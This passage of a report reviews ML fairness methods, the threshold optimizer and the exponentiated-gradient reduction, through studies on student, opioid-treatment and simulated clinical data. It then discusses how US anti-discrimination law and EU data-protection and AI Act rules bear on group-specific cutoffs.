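Another method had to bring true positive rates by gender within 5 points of each other. The gap between men and women was already only 3.5 points, so the problem was probably a third category, unknown gender, which had 42 students in the test set and a true positive rate of 67%. The method changed 4,842 predictions, and the share of struggling students whom the model missed rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre", because the measure on the college's dashboard improves while students become less likely to get help.

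The published rates imply that only 18 of the 42 students with unknown gender finished their programs. Three methods raised this group's true positive rate from 67% to 72%, which is one more student correctly identified.

### Both methods on opioid treatment records

*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues, 2026) compared the threshold optimizer and the reduction on national US records of 366,825 outpatient treatment episodes for opioid addiction. The models used information from admission to predict whether a patient would drop out early and whether treatment would last more than 180 days. The models were only moderately accurate. When one patient who dropped out and one who didn't were picked at random, the patient who dropped out had the higher predicted risk 66% to 69% of the time.

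Without a fairness method, the models wrongly predicted early dropout much more often for Black patients than for white patients. The table gives the gap in false positive rates, in percentage points.

| Model | No fairness method | Reduction | Threshold optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 29.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Random forest | 25.3 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Boosted trees | 26.8 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
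| Neural network | 28.3 | Not tested | 19.9 |

For these predictions, the threshold optimizer left a smaller gap than the reduction with all three models that allowed a comparison. For the other outcome, whether treatment would last more than 180 days, the reduction sometimes left the smaller gap. With random forests, it left a racial gap of 0.4 points, compared with 1.3 for the threshold optimizer.

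The threshold optimizer largely failed with the neural network. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network's scores were too close to 0 or 1 for new cutoffs to make much difference. This explanation is doubtful, because the threshold optimizer can randomize and so can equalize error rates even for a model that gives only yes-or-no predictions. A software setting or a difference between the fitting and test data may have caused the failure.

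Wang and colleagues did not try the reduction on the neural network because they considered such models unsuited to weighting individual records during training. However, Aalmoes and colleagues did train neural networks with the reduction.

Both methods often narrowed a gap by raising the error rate of at least one group. In some cases, the threshold optimizer increased false positives in both groups. Whether that is acceptable depends on what is done for patients predicted to drop out. If a patient would have stayed anyway, extra counselling uses staff time, and closer monitoring could also burden the patient.

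Wang and colleagues recommend the reduction to organizations that can retrain their models and want to set explicit limits on the gaps. They recommend the threshold optimizer when the model is fixed, for example because a vendor supplies it or a hospital has already validated it. Their study did not test either method in a clinic.

### An audit of 16 simulated diseases

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, audited risk models for 16 diseases using only simulated patients. For each disease, they generated three sets of 12,000 patients, with features that acted as proxies for social disadvantage. They chose a separate cutoff for each type of health insurance to minimize the equalized-odds gap while keeping at least 96% of the original accuracy.

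The gap narrowed in all 48 runs, by 28.5 points on average. For diabetes, it fell from 54 to 24 points, so a large disparity remained. Unlike the threshold optimizer, this procedure did not randomize, and cutoffs alone often can't equalize both error rates. The accuracy requirement and a search that can miss the best solution may also have limited the improvement. Recalibrating the scores separately for each group made them more reliable as probabilities, but narrowed the equalized-odds gap in only 19 of the 48 runs.

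The audit also shows why a hospital shouldn't take a statistically insignificant gap as proof of equal treatment. The gap between age groups averaged 11 points but was not significant for any disease. The smallest age group had so few patients with a positive outcome that the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or more.

Roy and colleagues also point out that the right measure depends on how people use the score. A sepsis alert triggers an immediate check, so the most serious error is missing a patient who has sepsis. But intensive-care doctors may use the predicted risk of death itself when they discuss treatment with a family, and group cutoffs would not make that number more accurate.

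### Choosing a cutoff when places are limited

In *Operationalizing Fairness* (Singh, Kalita and Singh, 2026), a program can help only a fixed share C of people. The proposed method uses one cutoff for everybody. It first finds the cutoff τ_free that minimizes a weighted sum of missed cases, false alarms and the gap in true positive rates. It then compares this with τ(C), the lowest cutoff that keeps the program within capacity, and uses the higher of the two:

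$$\tau^*=\max\big(\tau(C),\,\tau_{\text{free}}\big)$$

Singh and colleagues tested this on three benchmark datasets. In more than 80% of the configurations, capacity determined the cutoff, so small changes to the weight on fairness had no effect. This is partly because the rule doesn't search above τ(C) once capacity is the limit, even though a higher cutoff might reduce the gap between groups enough to lower the weighted sum.

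A program with limited places can still use group cutoffs. Under demographic parity, a program with places for 25% of applicants could accept the highest-scoring 25% of each group. Under equal opportunity, it could raise the shared true positive rate until all the places are full. In both cases, capacity determines the shared rate, which the threshold optimizer would otherwise set to maximize accuracy.

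Randomization needs more care when places are limited. If 400 people each have an independent 50% chance of a place, the average number accepted is 200, but the actual number will often differ by 10 or more. Drawing exactly 200 of the 400 names at random gives everyone the same 50% chance and keeps to the limit. Either method could use such a lottery for people with the same probability of a "yes" if the organization decides their cases together.

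### Practical conditions for each method

McConvey and colleagues recommend that vendor contracts include a right to retraining, information about the training data, and regular audits. A customer could use such a contract to ask the vendor for a model trained with the reduction.

The threshold optimizer depends on a reliable record of each new person's group. The Ontario college knew every student's residency status, but only 47% of its student records showed whether the student was the first in their family to attend college. Guessing the missing values would weaken the correction, because wrong group labels leave part of the gap in place.

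Regulation B, the federal rule on equal credit, generally forbids US lenders from asking applicants about race or sex, with exceptions such as monitoring home loans. A lender without this information can't apply group cutoffs, and it can train a model with the reduction only if it estimates the missing attribute.

Random decisions can be hard to defend to the people they affect. US lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, and applicants cannot learn what to improve from a random draw. Organizations that want consistent decisions can choose grid search or, if the score has many values, the threshold optimizer under equal opportunity.

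LinkedIn and Meta have used related methods in live systems. LinkedIn engineers reported in 2019 that the company reorders recruiters' search results so that the gender mix near the top resembles that of all qualified candidates. In 2023, under a settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta began adjusting who sees housing advertisements so that the audience better matches the eligible population by sex and estimated race. Both systems adjust the output of existing models, but neither uses the threshold optimizer or the reduction, so they provide little evidence of how these two methods would perform in use.

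### US law on group cutoffs

US discrimination law distinguishes between disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex, and disparate impact, which is using an apparently neutral practice that disadvantages a group without sufficient justification. An organization that changes its decisions to reduce disparate impact may therefore commit disparate treatment.

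The clearest rule applies to employment. Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 amended Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. The amendment forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to "race norming", in which employment agencies ranked applicants only against others of the same race.

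The ban applies even when the employer wants to help a disadvantaged group. A threshold optimizer that sets hiring cutoffs by race or sex violates it if the model counts as an employment-related test. Section 106 does not mention age or disability, although other laws protect people on those grounds.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race and sex, but it has no clause about cutoffs like the one in Section 106. Singh and colleagues nevertheless regard group cutoffs in lending as illegal disparate treatment and describe their single cutoff as legally compliant. That description is too strong, because an employer that uses a single cutoff avoids the practice Section 106 bans but can still face a disparate-impact claim.

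The federal government has become less willing to bring such claims. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority (Executive Order 14281). In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its civil rights rules for organizations that receive its funding. Neither step changed Title VII, which has explicitly covered disparate impact since 1991. Workers can still sue, and employers must still show that a practice with a disparate impact is job-related and necessary for the business.

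In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate-impact liability from Regulation B, which covers lending. Lenders should check the rule's current wording. Weaker disparate-impact enforcement gives organizations less reason to correct a disparity, but it does not make group-specific cutoffs legal where the law bans them.

### Whether inferring the group is legally different

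Lohaus and colleagues list Agarwal and colleagues' paper among several in which a model counts as free of disparate treatment if it doesn't receive the sensitive attribute at decision time. They call this an oversimplification, because a model can infer the attribute from other features.

Lohaus and colleagues start from the premise that it doesn't matter how a decision-maker learns a person's group. If an employer may not treat applicants differently by sex, that rule applies whether the employer reads their sex on a form or infers it from a photograph. Their own two-headed network estimates a person's group and changes the score accordingly, which they consider disparate treatment by design.

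Lohaus and colleagues finally extend the conclusion to ordinary networks trained under a fairness constraint. US courts accept indirect evidence of discriminatory intent, such as a pattern of treating some people better than others who differ only in a protected characteristic. In the experiments, the constrained networks made nearly the same decisions as the two-headed network. Lohaus and colleagues argue that courts that judge a system by its pattern of decisions should therefore treat both kinds of network alike.

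*Hunt v. Cromartie*, a dispute over the boundaries of a voting district, is weaker support than they suggest. They cite it as a case in which the plaintiffs proved that location had served as a proxy for race, but the Supreme Court held in 1999 that the legislature's motive was still in dispute, and in 2001 it ruled for the state. The case is still consistent with the general principle that a proxy can be evidence of intent.

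A bigger difficulty is deciding which people are similar. Lohaus and colleagues compare people who get the same score from an unconstrained model. They acknowledge that this comparison fails if the model learned from biased outcomes. For example, if managers used to underrate women, a man and a woman with the same predicted rating may not be equally good at the job.

People with the same score can also have different features. If two applicants have identical features but differ in sex, a retrained model that doesn't receive sex gives them the same chance of a "yes", while the threshold optimizer may not. This gives the retrained model a legal advantage when the features reveal little about group membership. The advantage is much smaller for photographs, which usually reveal a person's sex.

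Legal scholars disagree about when algorithms may use group membership to make decisions fairer. In the summary by Lohaus and colleagues, Joshua Kroll and coauthors (2017) consider it safest to build nondiscrimination into an algorithm's initial design and riskier to change people's scores later. Deborah Hellman (2020) argues that even using a protected attribute at decision time can sometimes be acceptable, because disparate treatment depends on intent. Jason Bent (2019) argues that using race to impose a fairness constraint shows an intent to treat races differently, even if the model uses race only in training.

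In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding the results of a firefighter promotion exam because too few Black candidates had scored high enough. But the Court said that before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. A developer could argue that training under a fairness constraint is design of this kind, and the ruling gives that argument some support. It doesn't settle the question, because the Court did not consider a test that infers candidates' race or sex and adjusts their scores accordingly.

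Lohaus and colleagues take a position between Kroll and Bent. They think the design argument relies on ignorance of how a model works, which probing the model can remove. Bent would count any decision that the constraint changes as evidence of disparate treatment. Lohaus and colleagues reply that retraining alone changes some decisions, so the evidence has to come from systematic differences across many people. They conclude that legality depends on the particular model and data, and want lawmakers to explicitly allow fairness methods.

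Their argument is strongest for image models under strict demographic parity, which is what they tested. None of the court cases they cite involves a model trained under a fairness constraint, and they did not test the exponentiated-gradient reduction. An employer that uses the reduction therefore has a better defence against Section 106 than one that uses group cutoffs, but the defence could still fail.

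### EU rules on sensitive data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organizations from processing special categories of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The rules for both fairness methods are therefore stricter when groups are defined by ethnicity than by sex.

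Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, makes an exception that allows providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, to process special categories of data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

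A provider could meet these conditions while training a model with the reduction or fitting the threshold optimizer's cutoffs. But running the threshold optimizer requires the attribute of every new applicant for as long as the system is in use. Article 10(5) also refers to examining training, validation and test data, and it covers the system's provider rather than the bank or employer that uses it. The most natural reading is that it doesn't authorize using ethnicity at decision time. An organization would need another exception, such as explicit consent, which job applicants may not feel free to refuse.

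In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to organizations that use AI systems and to systems that are not high-risk. This would remove one obstacle to using the attribute at decision time, but the proposal kept the duty to delete the data. Because Parliament and the Council can amend the proposal, organizations should check the consolidated text of the Act before they rely on the exception.

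An organization allowed to process the data still needs a legal basis for treating people differently. Lohaus and colleagues note that EU law gives organizations more freedom than US law to correct indirect discrimination, the EU counterpart of disparate impact, but the EU's Court of Justice has set limits. In *Marschall* (1997), it allowed an employer to prefer equally qualified women where women were underrepresented, as long as the employer considered each male candidate's circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a rule that automatically preferred less qualified women. A lower hiring cutoff for women could have the same effect as that rule, unless the employer can show that the scores understate women's qualifications.
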